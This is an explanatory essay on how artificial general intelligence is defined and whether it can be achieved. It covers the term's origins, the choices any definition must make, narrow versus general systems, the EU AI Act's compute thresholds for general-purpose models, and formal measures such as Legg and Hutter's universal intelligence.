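# Definitions of artificial general intelligence and the dispute over whether it can be achieved

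## Where the term came from and what a definition has to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial intelligence system with broad ability, unlike narrow AI, which does one task or a small family of tasks. People usually judge the breadth against human ability. A chess program that beats every grandmaster but can do nothing else is narrow. Most people would consider a machine general if it could keep accounts, draft a contract and plan a shipment about as well as a person, and learn a new trade when asked. Several of the largest AI companies name AGI as their goal, but there is no agreed test for it, and the concept was already vague before the term was coined.

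### A broad aim and a field of single problems

In August 1955, John McCarthy of Dartmouth College, Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories asked for funds to bring ten people together for two months the following summer. Their request, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, started from the conjecture that a machine can in principle simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence". They wanted machines to use language, form concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They conceded that the computers of the day might be too slow and too small for this, but they thought the larger obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of those computers.

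The roboticist Rodney Brooks pointed out in *The Origins of “Artificial Intelligence”* (2018) that the proposal does not define intelligence, and he found that the phrase “artificial intelligence” caught on without a definition. The proposal's four signatories forecast only a significant advance on one or more of their problems. The AI entrepreneur Peter Voss and the computer scientist Mlađan Jovanović nevertheless cite it in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) when they write that McCarthy expected to reach human-like general thinking within a few months.

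Some early projects aimed at general intelligence, including the General Problem Solver, a program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, and Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project. Both fell short, and Wang and Goertzel, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2012 book on the theory of AGI, hold that such failures made mainstream researchers wary of large ambitions. By the 1970s and 1980s most of them had turned to problems in one domain at a time, according to Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction last updated in February 2026. Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, called the programs of this period "performance programs", highly competent within one area of expertise and useless outside it. Nilsson (1995), in *Eye on the Prize*, expected the field to return to general programs, which would use the specialised ones as tools.

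Researchers disagree about whether the turn was a loss. Its defenders say it brought rigour by replacing intuition with theorems and experiments, and toy examples with real applications. Wang and Goertzel answer that the results on narrow problems never combined into one working mind, because nobody knows how to fit them together. Brooks denies that researchers ever gave up the original aim of general intelligence. He says they worked on simplified worlds of wooden blocks because their tools allowed progress there. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, since Brooks is describing what researchers hoped for, while Wang and Goertzel are describing what the researchers' programs could do.

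### One name, two inventions

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper about war, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote it for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology, a meeting about the prospect of manufacturing with molecule-sized machines. He argued that nuclear weapons had produced a stalemate between the great powers, and that either self-copying factories or AI good enough to automate military production entirely could end it. Either technology would let a country multiply its arsenal so fast that a rival could not safely wait.

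In Gubrud's analysis, people slowed this process because they tire, make mistakes and sometimes refuse to fight. He therefore needed a term for machines that could take over their work in general, which *Nanotechnology and International Security* defines as "AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". The systems must also be able to acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and be usable in nearly any part of industry or warfare that would otherwise need a human mind. Gubrud's examples range from managing a mine to planning a battle. He did not require the machines to resemble brains inside.

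The AI researchers who later made the term popular did not know of Gubrud's paper. Around 2001 or 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection of papers on machines that could think at least as broadly as people do. Their working title was "Real AI". Goertzel explained in a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that he thought this title too provocative because narrow AI is also real AI in its own way. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence".

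Goertzel gives this account in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. In a later interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)*, he could no longer say whether the suggestion came from Legg or Voss, and Voss and Jovanović credit Goertzel, Legg and Voss jointly. These are all recollections by people who took part, and who suggested the name matters less than the reasoning behind it. Psychologists use "general intelligence", or the *g* factor, for what IQ tests are supposed to measure across different kinds of mental task, and the new name put "artificial" in front of it. Goertzel never loved the term. He noted that no real system is totally general and that nobody has a clear idea what intelligence is.

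The book, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), *Artificial General Intelligence*, was published at the end of November 2006 according to the publisher's record, though Goertzel remembers 2005. About forty researchers, by Wang's count, had already met at a workshop in Washington on 20 and 21 May 2006, and Goertzel and Wang (2007) published its proceedings as *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence*. Annual conferences followed from 2008 and a journal from 2009. In 2018 Brooks counted 47 papers in the journal's first ten years, none of them about a built system that showed intelligence in any meaningful way. He also complained that a catchy name had led journalists to think the pursuit of human-level AI was new.

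The participants agreed that researchers should study intelligence as a whole, but they never settled on a definition. Twenty years later, the AGI Society still leaves the definition open. Its *Events* page lists the nineteenth conference for July 2026 in San Francisco, and in its *Call for Papers* the organisers promised to "embrace different interpretations" of the term.

### Strong AI, consciousness and superintelligence

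At the time of the book, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil was using "strong AI" for roughly what Goertzel meant. Goertzel and Pennachin avoided the term for two reasons. It implies that every other system is "weak", which is an odd description of a program that had beaten the world chess champion. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for John Searle's sense of the term, the claim that a suitably programmed computer has a mind. AGI is a claim about what a system can do, so showing that a machine can do everything a person can do at a desk would not settle whether it has a mind.

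Most definitions of AGI don't mention consciousness, and Gubrud explicitly excluded it from his. But Antonio Chella and Riccardo Manzotti, in a chapter that Wang and Goertzel summarise, conclude that general intelligence requires consciousness. If they are right, any AGI would be conscious. That would be a discovery about how general ability arises, however, and researchers would still test for AGI by looking at the ability.

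Superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. It requires more ability than AGI does, though the gap may be smaller in practice than in the definitions. Gubrud observed that a human specialist takes some twenty years to educate, while anyone with the hardware can copy a program at once, and the copies do not get tired or distracted. He concluded, "Merely to reproduce human intelligence is thus probably to surpass human capability". That holds for speed and quantity of work, but it does not follow that a million copies of an average engineer would have the ideas of the best one.

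The early history of AGI also overlaps with that of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to exceed the current limits of the human body, lifespan and mind. Goertzel knew some of the people he wrote to about the book, including Voss, from transhumanist circles. But someone can want longer lives without expecting thinking machines, or build such machines without wanting to change human nature.

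### Five choices in every definition

A definition of AGI works as a measuring procedure, and whoever writes one has to make five choices, openly or by default.

Definitions differ on which tasks count. Gubrud counted everything in industry and warfare that needs a human mind, including flying an aircraft. Voss and Jovanović leave out physical skill and sharp senses. They call their model "Helen-Hawking", after Helen Keller and Stephen Hawking, whose physical limits did not diminish their intellects. Wang finds four readings of the word "general". A general system might be able to solve all problems, though no AGI researcher has proposed this as a goal. It might solve all the problems that humans can solve, or all that any computer could. Or it might only be able to *try* any problem that someone can put to it, with no guarantee of success.

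A definition has to settle the **reference standard**, which is the person, group or quantity the machine is compared with. "Human level" does not settle it, because humans differ so much. Voss and Jovanović define AGI by the abilities "typical for humans", but a few paragraphs later they illustrate its value with a machine that has the knowledge of a cancer expert, which hardly any typical human has.

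A definition has to settle **the threshold**, meaning how much of the standard the machine must reach and how evenly. The machine might have to match people on average, or in every area. A related question is how reliably it must succeed. Wang warns that when someone says a system has a certain capability, the evidence is often one successful demonstration, not proficiency across most cases.

A definition of AGI can be based on what a system does now or on how well it acquires abilities it lacks. Voss and Jovanović insist on the latter, and credit stored skill largely to the programmers who put it there. Wang and Goertzel took a similar line in 2007, requiring only that a system have the potential to solve any problem "given proper experience". A healthy infant meets that condition, though it would fail nearly any test of performance.

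A definition has to settle **which resources a system may use**, including tools, time and training data. Nilsson expected general programs to rely on specialised software much as people do, and a definition that forbids this may set a test that no office worker could pass. If a definition sets no limit on resources, a program with enough time can solve many puzzles by trying every possible answer, which few would call intelligence.

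An invented example shows how whether a system counts as AGI can depend on these choices. Suppose a company builds Clerk, a system that runs on a server and has no body. Testers give it a web browser, a spreadsheet and 100 desk tasks in ten groups of ten. Clerk completes 84, and the median office worker completes 70 with the same tools. Clerk is AGI under a definition that counts desk tasks, uses the median office worker as its standard, requires an equal or better total, measures performance and allows tools. The table changes one of these five choices at a time, while Clerk stays the same.

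| Choice changed | New setting | Clerk | Human standard | AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | As described above | 84 of 100 | 70 of 100 | Yes |
| Tasks | Add 50 physical tasks, such as cooking and repairs | 84 of 150 | 115 of 150 | No |
| Reference standard | A specialist in the field of each task | 84 of 100 | 95 of 100 | No |
| Threshold | Match the worker in all ten groups | Level or ahead in eight | Ahead in two | No |
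| Performance or learning | Score on ten cases of an unfamiliar procedure after a week's instruction | 2 of 10, as on the first day | 9 of 10, up from 2 | No |
| Resources | No browser or spreadsheet for either | 48 of 100 | 61 of 100 | No |

Two people who used definitions from different rows of this table could agree on every fact about Clerk and still disagree about whether it is AGI, and more testing would not resolve the disagreement. No single row is correct for all purposes. An employer deciding whether to buy Clerk has good reason to allow the tools, while a psychologist who wants to know how minds acquire skills will care most about the week of instruction. Even with only two settings for each of the five choices, there are thirty-two possible definitions.

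### Three questions about achievability

People who say AGI "can" or "cannot" be achieved may be answering any of three questions: whether AGI can exist at all, whether present methods can produce it, and whether it already exists. Present methods are mainly large neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of data, especially the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

The answers partly constrain one another. If it were proved that no machine can have general intelligence, the answer to all three questions would be no. An undisputed example of AGI would show that AGI is possible and, if it was built with present methods, that those methods suffice. A failure of present methods would not show that AGI is impossible. Voss and Jovanović thought it extremely unlikely in 2023 that language models would grow into AGI with minor enhancements, partly because such models do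 not go on learning after their training, but they proposed to reach AGI by a different design. Brooks in 2018 called AGI a very hard goal that nobody would reach soon, which is a much weaker claim than that it is impossible.

Each answer also depends on the five choices. If "general" means able to solve every computable problem, the best-known candidate is AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for an ideal agent, which would need infinite computing power. No physical machine could meet that definition, but this has no bearing on whether someone could build one as able as a person. Wang concludes from the lack of agreement that claims that AGI has arrived, or will arrive in a given year, are "only personal opinions". That seems right about the choice of a definition but too strong about the claims themselves, because once a speaker has specified the tasks, standard,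 threshold, kind of measurement and resources, others can check whether a given system passes.

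## Narrow applications and general systems

Narrow and general systems differ in what they can do and in how people build them. Suppose an insurer wants software that sends each incoming letter to the right one of twelve departments.

In the older way of building a program to sort an insurer's letters, developers start by defining the task, which is to give each letter one of twelve labels. They collect 50,000 old letters and a record of which department dealt with each. They choose a method that suits the problem, train a model on most of the letters and test it on the rest. If it sorts enough of them correctly, the insurer installs it. The program can't summarise a letter or draft a reply, and for either job the developers would have to start again with new data.

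In the newer approach, developers gather an enormous amount of text on a wide range of subjects and train one large model to predict each next fragment from what comes before it. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer is always the fragment that follows. Researchers call this self-supervised learning. The developers then train the model further to follow instructions. The insurer can describe its twelve departments in plain English, paste in a letter and ask where it belongs. The next day, a clerk can ask the same model for a summary, even though its developers specified neither task in advance.

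### Whose intelligence solves the problem

Voss and Jovanović hold that in the first process the general intelligence belongs to the developer, who had to recognize that the insurer's problem was one of sorting, choose the examples and work out why the first attempt failed. The program contains only the results of that thinking. They call this external intelligence. A system with internal intelligence would acquire and keep adding to its own knowledge and skills, and improve through experience without its developers intervening.

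Voss and Jovanović also describe a "Narrow AI trap" that affects even projects aimed at AGI. People want to show the most progress in the shortest time, and the quickest way to raise a benchmark score is often to have clever humans work on that benchmark. Voss and Jovanović expect early AGI systems to score very badly on existing tests. This makes their view hard to check, because they would predict low scores for both promising and useless systems.

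Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, fits their description well. Its engineers took advice from grandmasters, wrote the rules for judging a position and built chips that searched millions of positions a second. The engineers could have applied their skills to a program for the board game Go, but they could have reused little of Deep Blue itself.

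AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is harder to classify. Its engineers gave it the rules of a game but no advice on how to play well. It played against itself, and a neural network learned from the results which moves were promising. Much the same method produced very strong players of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network could not play Go. The finished chess player, though it had taught itself, was as narrow as Deep Blue. The method was limited too, because it relied on fixed rules and a clear result. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) points out that such "general" methods still succeed by exploiting strong structure in a family of tasks.

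A current language model can discuss a chess opening, a lease and a faulty program with a single set of learned parameters. Deep Blue's programmers supplied its solution, so the intelligence was their own. A language model's developers choose the data and decide when the learning stops, but they never knew most of the facts the model can supply, so its skill is not theirs in the same way. Voss and Jovanović instead object to language models because they do not go on learning after training.

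### General models in narrow products

Most new applications of language models combine the two processes. Developers still specify a task, collect data, engineer a solution and test it, as in the older process, but they start with a model that can already read. The insurer's developers take a general-purpose model, a single trained model that people can use for many tasks its makers did not specify. They may fine-tune it, or train it further on a modest number of examples from their own field. Then they build a harness, the software around a model that supplies its prompts, tools and memory. The harness might look up the customer's policy, add it to the letter, prompt the model for a department and a reason, and pass doubtful cases to a person. Finally, the developers test the whole system on old letters.

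In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) argues that a human still has to choose the wording of the prompt, the pace of the fine-tuning, and the documents to retrieve. "The human has been moved, not removed," he writes. He grants that larger models cover a far wider range of tasks, but he sees only partial progress toward systems that adapt to a new task without human redesign, and almost none toward systems that change their own structure to suit a problem.

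His count includes too much. Setting the pace of fine-tuning is engineering. Describing a job in ordinary language is like briefing a new employee, and nobody concludes that the manager who does this did the employee's thinking. Many prompts also spell out the method step by step, and in those cases the human has solved part of the problem.

Whether the result is narrow or general depends on what counts as part of the system. The bare model can attempt thousands of tasks, and some researchers already call such models general, but the insurer's product may do one task and refuse everything else. The product may also have abilities that the bare model lacks, such as a record of last week's letters. On ARC, a family of puzzle tests, changing only the harness, the software around the model, can greatly change a model's score.

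One way to measure generality is by how much work people must do for each additional task, and by this measure it comes in degrees. Deep Blue's engineers would have needed to build a new machine, and AlphaZero's would have needed a new training run. A fine-tuned model needs a batch of examples, and a model that works from a prompt needs a paragraph.

### General-purpose models in EU law

European lawmakers still had to distinguish general-purpose models from other AI. The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives developers of general-purpose models separate duties, because other firms build products on those models and need to know what they can do. Since August 2025, these developers have had to document their models, pass information to the firms that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

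The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reproduce the legal definition of a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", is capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can form part of many different systems or applications. The definition applies however the developer puts the model on the market, but exempts models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Commission found it unworkable to list the abilities such a model must have, so it set an indicative criterion: more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) in training, plus the ability to generate language, or to generate images or video from text.

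By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes six operations per parameter (a value adjusted during training) for each token (a fragment of text). A model with one billion parameters would reach 10²³ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission concedes that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for generality, and its examples include a case where the criterion gives the wrong answer.

| The Commission's example | Training compute | Meets the criterion? | General-purpose? |
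|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on a broad range of text | 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes | Likely |
| Language model unable to do a wide range of tasks | 10²² FLOP | No | No |
| Model that only transcribes speech | 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes | No |
| Model that only plays chess or video games | 10²⁴ FLOP | No | No |

Conversely, a model below the threshold counts if it is unusually general. Policy also influenced the threshold. *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison by the law firm Orrick, shows that the consultation draft proposed 10²² FLOP. The Commission raised the figure tenfold after deciding that the smaller models among its reference examples were academic or non-profit research projects, which it did not think representative of the models the Act should cover.

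The definition does not require a model to match a person at anything, and "competently" and "wide range" set a much lower threshold than most definitions of AGI do. The criterion is looser still, because it measures the compute used to train a model, not what the model can do. The Commission chose 10²³ FLOP as typical for a model with a billion parameters, while *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) counts models with 3 to 32 billion parameters as small. Above a second threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption concerns models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the comparison is with other models rather than with people.

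The law also covers general-purpose models adapted to narrow tasks. A firm that fine-tunes someone else's model takes on the duties of a general-purpose model's provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Few firms use that much, so the insurer could fine-tune a general-purpose model to sort letters without becoming the provider of a new one.

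### Whether human intelligence is general

Most definitions of AGI use a human standard. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, think this is a mistake because human intelligence is not general either. Evolution shaped people for the tasks that mattered to their survival. Walking feels easier to people than chess, though it is harder for computers. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, who plays far worse than programs that are not particularly difficult to write. They argue that Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other humans, and that people overlook such limits because they cannot see their own blind spots.

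Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that this confuses general with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with him. Hassabis holds that a brain, given enough time, memory and data, could learn anything that a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little time, memory or data, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

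They are right about the sliver, but the Carlsen example concerns how well people do a task, while generality concerns how many tasks they can do. A family doctor knows less about hearts than a cardiologist but has a broader knowledge of medicine. People can learn to play passable chess, drive a lorry and keep accounts, and most definitions of AGI refer to that breadth.

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, a 1997 mathematical result. Every learning or optimisation method does equally well when averaged over all possible problems, so a method can do better on some problems only by doing worse on others. They add that if a system divides a fixed amount of energy E equally among n tasks, each task gets E/n, which approaches zero as n grows.

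The theorem rules out a system that is best at everything, but it has little bearing on the tasks people care about, because its average includes an immense number of problems with no pattern to learn. Learning to read helps with both law and medicine, contrary to the budget argument's assumption that tasks share nothing. Training on one task may also worsen performance on another when both rely on the same limited space in a network, which researchers call negative transfer. Goldfeder and colleagues cite AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as proof of what a model built for a single problem can achieve. How much performance a system loses by being general thus depends on how far useful tasks overlap, which is an empirical question.

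In place of AGI, Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and at useful tasks beyond human reach. They would measure it by how fast it acquires new skills. The proposal drops the demand that one system hold every skill at once, but it is hardly less ambitious, since a system that met it would pass nearly any definition of AGI that looks at learning and would exceed most of them. Timing how fast a system learns still requires a list of things to learn, although Goldfeder and colleagues object to performance tests because they need an ever-growing list of benchmarks. The proposal also leaves open which tasks count as useful.

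### Many specialists in place of one generalist

If no single system needs every skill, a collection of systems might cover them all. Drexler (2019) developed a version of this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence*, written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He starts from the premise that AI systems come from research and development and exist to provide services, such as translation or image recognition. Research and development is itself a set of tasks, which include interpreting a request, suggesting a design, building the system, testing it, and monitoring it in use. As developers automate those tasks, creating new services becomes a service too. Someone who needs a skill that no existing system has can then order a system that has it.

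Drexler called the result comprehensive AI services. In workshop slides titled *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he wrote that the word "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as "general" in AGI. He saw no need for a single agent that rewrites itself to become more capable. A translation program doesn't need the machinery for developing AI, and developers can thoroughly test a stable, single-purpose product before they release it. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, critics of the pursuit of AGI, also want systems with well-defined tasks.

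Belova and colleagues at Princeton propose a similar design because they worry about energy use and shallow reasoning. They want small expert models, each superhuman in one field, to work together under an orchestrator model. Given a question about diabetic kidney disease, for example, the orchestrator would split it into parts and send them to models specializing in diabetes, kidneys, the heart and drugs, with each part sent after the ones it depends on. The specialist models would exchange information, and a final stage would check the combined answer against clinical guidelines. A hospital could add a model for a rare disease without retraining the others.

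Their evidence concerns parts of this scheme more than the whole. They report that a medical model with 32 billion parameters, trained on about 24,000 reasoning exercises, outperformed larger general models on 3,675 medical questions. In another experiment, a model less than half that size beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, both since superseded, on the hardest medical reasoning tasks. These results show that a small specialist model can outperform general models in its own field, but not that a hundred specialists can answer a question outside all of their fields.

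Neither proposal counts against AGI as most definitions describe it. Drexler presents his services as a model of general intelligence. Belova and colleagues expect their society of models to approach the breadth of AGI as it grows, and they think this would make a single all-purpose model unnecessary. If Clerk, the invented office system, turned out to be a dozen specialized models behind one interface, its score would be the same, so a definition based on ability would still classify it the same way.

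The difficulty lies with the orchestrator, the component that coordinates the specialists. To divide up an unfamiliar problem, it has to understand the problem well enough to know which fields it touches, what to ask first and when two experts contradict each other. Belova and colleagues describe the orchestrator as a lightweight general-purpose model. If such a model is enough, specialists can replace the large generalist. But the orchestrator will itself have to be a large generalist if the hard part of most new problems is working out what kind of problem they are.

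### Broad training as a route to narrow skill

Narrow systems may also depend on general ones to be built. Drexler used translation to show that a narrow service can need wide knowledge. A translation program only takes in text and produces text, but to translate a chemistry textbook or a historical novel well, it needs some knowledge of chemistry or history. He thought that training on indefinitely broad collections of text could improve the program's translations, even though it would use what it learned only to translate.

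The medical specialist in Belova and colleagues supports this. It began as a language model and became an expert through fine-tuning, so the 24,000 exercises did not have to teach it English. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves say that a system able to specialise in many tasks must first learn generic knowledge, and they recommend self-supervised learning for this. A developer can pay for that stage once and spread the cost over thousands of applications, so a general model may be the cheapest starting point even for a buyer who wants only one skill.

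The saving depends on the field and the volume of work. Text about proteins is a poor substitute for the protein structure data that AlphaFold learned from. A large model also costs more each time it runs, so a firm with one simple task and millions of cases has reason to prefer a smaller one. The insurer might have a large general model label its old letters, then train a small model on those labels to sort new letters each day.

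## Formal measures of general intelligence

Several researchers have tried to measure general intelligence with a formula. Writing one requires deciding which tasks count, how much each counts, and whether a system gets credit for what it already knows. The best-known formula measures how much a system achieves, while the main alternative measures how efficiently it learns. The alternative led to a series of puzzle tests on which AI companies now compete.

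### Reward across all computable environments

In *Universal Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) compared definitions of intelligence by psychologists and AI researchers and settled on their own: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Goertzel credits Legg with the name "artificial general intelligence".

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds to them. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent then picks its next action. The reward conveys the goal without language, much as a trainer uses treats to show a dog what to do. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps both coins after a correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins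 are heavily biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess.

The formula adds up the agent's results over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent: a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, based on everything that has happened so far |
| μ | One environment: a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward |
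| E | All environments whose rules a computer can calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1 |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward that the agent can expect, on average, in environment μ |
| K(μ) | The length in bits of the shortest program that describes environment μ on a chosen "reference machine" |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The weight of environment μ, which halves with every extra bit |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence, a score between 0 and 1 |

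The cap on total reward let Legg and Hutter avoid fixing one time limit for all tasks. The choice of limit can change which agent scores higher. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, while another earns 0.2 per turn for 80 turns as it explores, and 1 per turn from then on. After 100 turns the quick agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 turns the explorer leads by 936 to 900. An environment with a finite total reward has to offer more on some turns than on others, so how soon an agent needs to do well depends on the environment.

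Legg and Hutter give the most weight to simple environments, since there are infinitely many environments and they cannot all be weighted equally. This choice follows Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter regard the preference for 10 as part of intelligence, so their weighting rewards, on average, an agent that expects simple patterns.

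Legg and Hutter judge success on average, so an intelligent choice can still turn out badly. In another of their examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn. The player gets the note for a yes and loses it for a no. By the thirteenth note any sensible player is saying yes, but this time the questioner shoots anyone who does. A player not intelligent enough to have spotted the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still call yes the intelligent answer, because a good measure should credit the choice most likely to succeed given what the player knows.

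*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the formula. This disagreement is serious because every weight in the sum comes from the razor.

Deep Blue does badly on this measure. It earns a very high reward at chess, but chess has a small weight because describing its rules takes a fairly long program, and Deep Blue earns little anywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learning program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward after which observations, and picks the best one nine times out of ten. They also wondered whether a person would score much higher than some learning programs, because much of the human brain is specialised for handling input from the human senses.

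AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, achieves the highest possible score. Before each action, it considers every computable environment that could have produced its experience so far, weighting each by its simplicity and by how well it predicts that experience. It then calculates the reward that every possible course of action would bring across these environments and takes the action with the highest expected total.

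### How the reference machine can change the ranking

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, which the reference machine determines in this formula. The reference machine is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and there are infinitely many to choose from.

An invented example shows what difference the choice of machine can make. Suppose only three environments exist. On machine A, their shortest programs are 2, 3 and 4 bits long, which gives them weights of 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625. On machine B, the shortest program for the first environment is only 1 bit long, so its weight is 0.5. A specialist earns the full reward of 1 in the first environment and nothing elsewhere, while a generalist earns 0.6 in all three.

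| | Weight on machine A | Weight on machine B | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Environment 2 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Environment 3 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.6 |
| **Score on machine A** | | | 0.25 | 0.2625 |
| **Score on machine B** | | | 0.5 | 0.4125 |

The generalist is more intelligent on machine A and the specialist is more intelligent on machine B, though neither agent has changed. The order flips when the first weight rises above about 0.28.

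Legg and Hutter knew of this problem. Machine B can run any program written for machine A once it has a translator, so switching from A to B lengthens a shortest program by at most the length of the translator. But even a 20-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple machines to make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents, but they admitted that nobody had found an elegant way to single out one machine.

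*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that the choice of reference machine can make AIXI stick to a bad policy. Given any computable policy, such as doing nothing, the paper describes an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but never gives any reward again once the agent departs from it, an outcome the paper calls "hell". On a suitable reference machine, this environment has a very short program and so a very large weight. An AIXI built on that machine starts out nearly certain that departing from the policy leads to hell. It never tests this belief because it expects a test to end all reward, and following the policy produces no evidence against the belief. It will keep doing nothing as long as it expects more than a trifling reward from doing so.

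If the chosen policy is terrible, this AIXI scores close to the minimum on an ordinary reference machine. Conversely, any computable policy, including doing nothing, scores close to the maximum on some reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is only a relative standard of intelligence.

Leike and Hutter proved that bad machines exist, but they call their own examples unnatural, and nothing in their proofs suggests that measures based on two ordinary programming languages would rate Deep Blue differently. However, nobody can say exactly what makes a machine natural. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily each can simulate the others, but the stable ranking he sought does not exist. Another idea is to admit only machines with short translators to and from an agreed machine, but someone would still have to choose that machine,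 and the rule might not exclude the bad ones. By Leike and Hutter's figures, a 10-bit translator is enough to run an ordinary machine's programs on one that makes AIXI obey a prescribed policy as long as it expects at least a thousandth of the maximum reward.

### What nobody can compute or certify

Even if everyone agreed on a machine, nobody could calculate the score exactly. The calculation requires finding the shortest program that produces a given output, which means ruling out every shorter program. Some of those will still be running when checked, and there is no general way to tell whether a running program will ever stop.

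Legg and Hutter accept that their definition is incomputable, but they distinguish a definition from a test. They compare intelligence with randomness, which mathematicians can define as the absence of any significant regularity, though no one can check a sequence for every regularity. If randomness were defined by a fixed list of checks, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. This is a fair defence of an incomputable definition, and also a reason not to define intelligence by a fixed benchmark.

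For a practical test, they suggested generating random programs, placing the agent in the environments these programs describe, and weighting the results by program length. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) found that approximating the measure is far from straightforward, because a computer can only approach the true value in the limit.

Goldfeder and colleagues, who propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, reject this definition as infeasible because of their argument about finite resources. That would be a good objection if the formula set a pass mark, but it is a scale, and a modest system can still be scored on it.

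*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines AGI only relative to a family of tasks, a distribution that sets how often each task comes up, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of time, memory and other resources. It does not try to cover all environments. To count as AGI on these terms, an agent must meet nine conditions. Most concern ability, such as breadth, quick adaptation, and transfer from one task to another, but the agent must also judge its own chances of success accurately and respect constraints.

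Majumdar proves that the same agent can be AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof uses two distributions, one consisting only of a task the agent does well and the other only of a task it does badly. In practice, this means that Clerk, the invented office system, which matched or beat the median worker in eight of ten groups of tasks, could easily fall short in an office where most of the work belonged to the other two.

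A small change in the task distribution can destroy the property only if the agent is already close to the limit on failures. The proof therefore establishes less than the further claim that arbitrarily small changes can destroy it. For example, if the definition tolerates failure on 5% of tasks and the agent fails at none of its usual ones, more than 5% of the tasks would have to change before the agent no longer met the definition.

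The result on certification uses Rice's theorem (1953), which states that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Being AGI is a property of behaviour, so Majumdar infers that no computable procedure can classify every possible agent as AGI or not AGI without error, and that no agent can classify itself this way. Plans for AI systems that improve themselves by first verifying their own generality would therefore be "ill-posed".

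Rice's theorem is a weaker obstacle to certifying AGI than it sounds. The theorem also rules out a perfect detector of programs that ever print the number 7, yet programmers routinely answer that question about particular programs. An inspector can test one system on a random sample of tasks and state a margin of error, and an engineer can show that a new design beats the old one without a procedure that judges every possible design. It is also doubtful that the theorem applies to Majumdar's definition, because the theorem concerns programs that may run forever, whereas Majumdar gives every agent a fixed budget. One could in principle run such an agent through any finite list of tasks and count its successes. A limit on certifying AGI would not prevent anyone from building it, though other researchers claim to have proved by a different argument that building it is intractable.

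### Efficiency of learning

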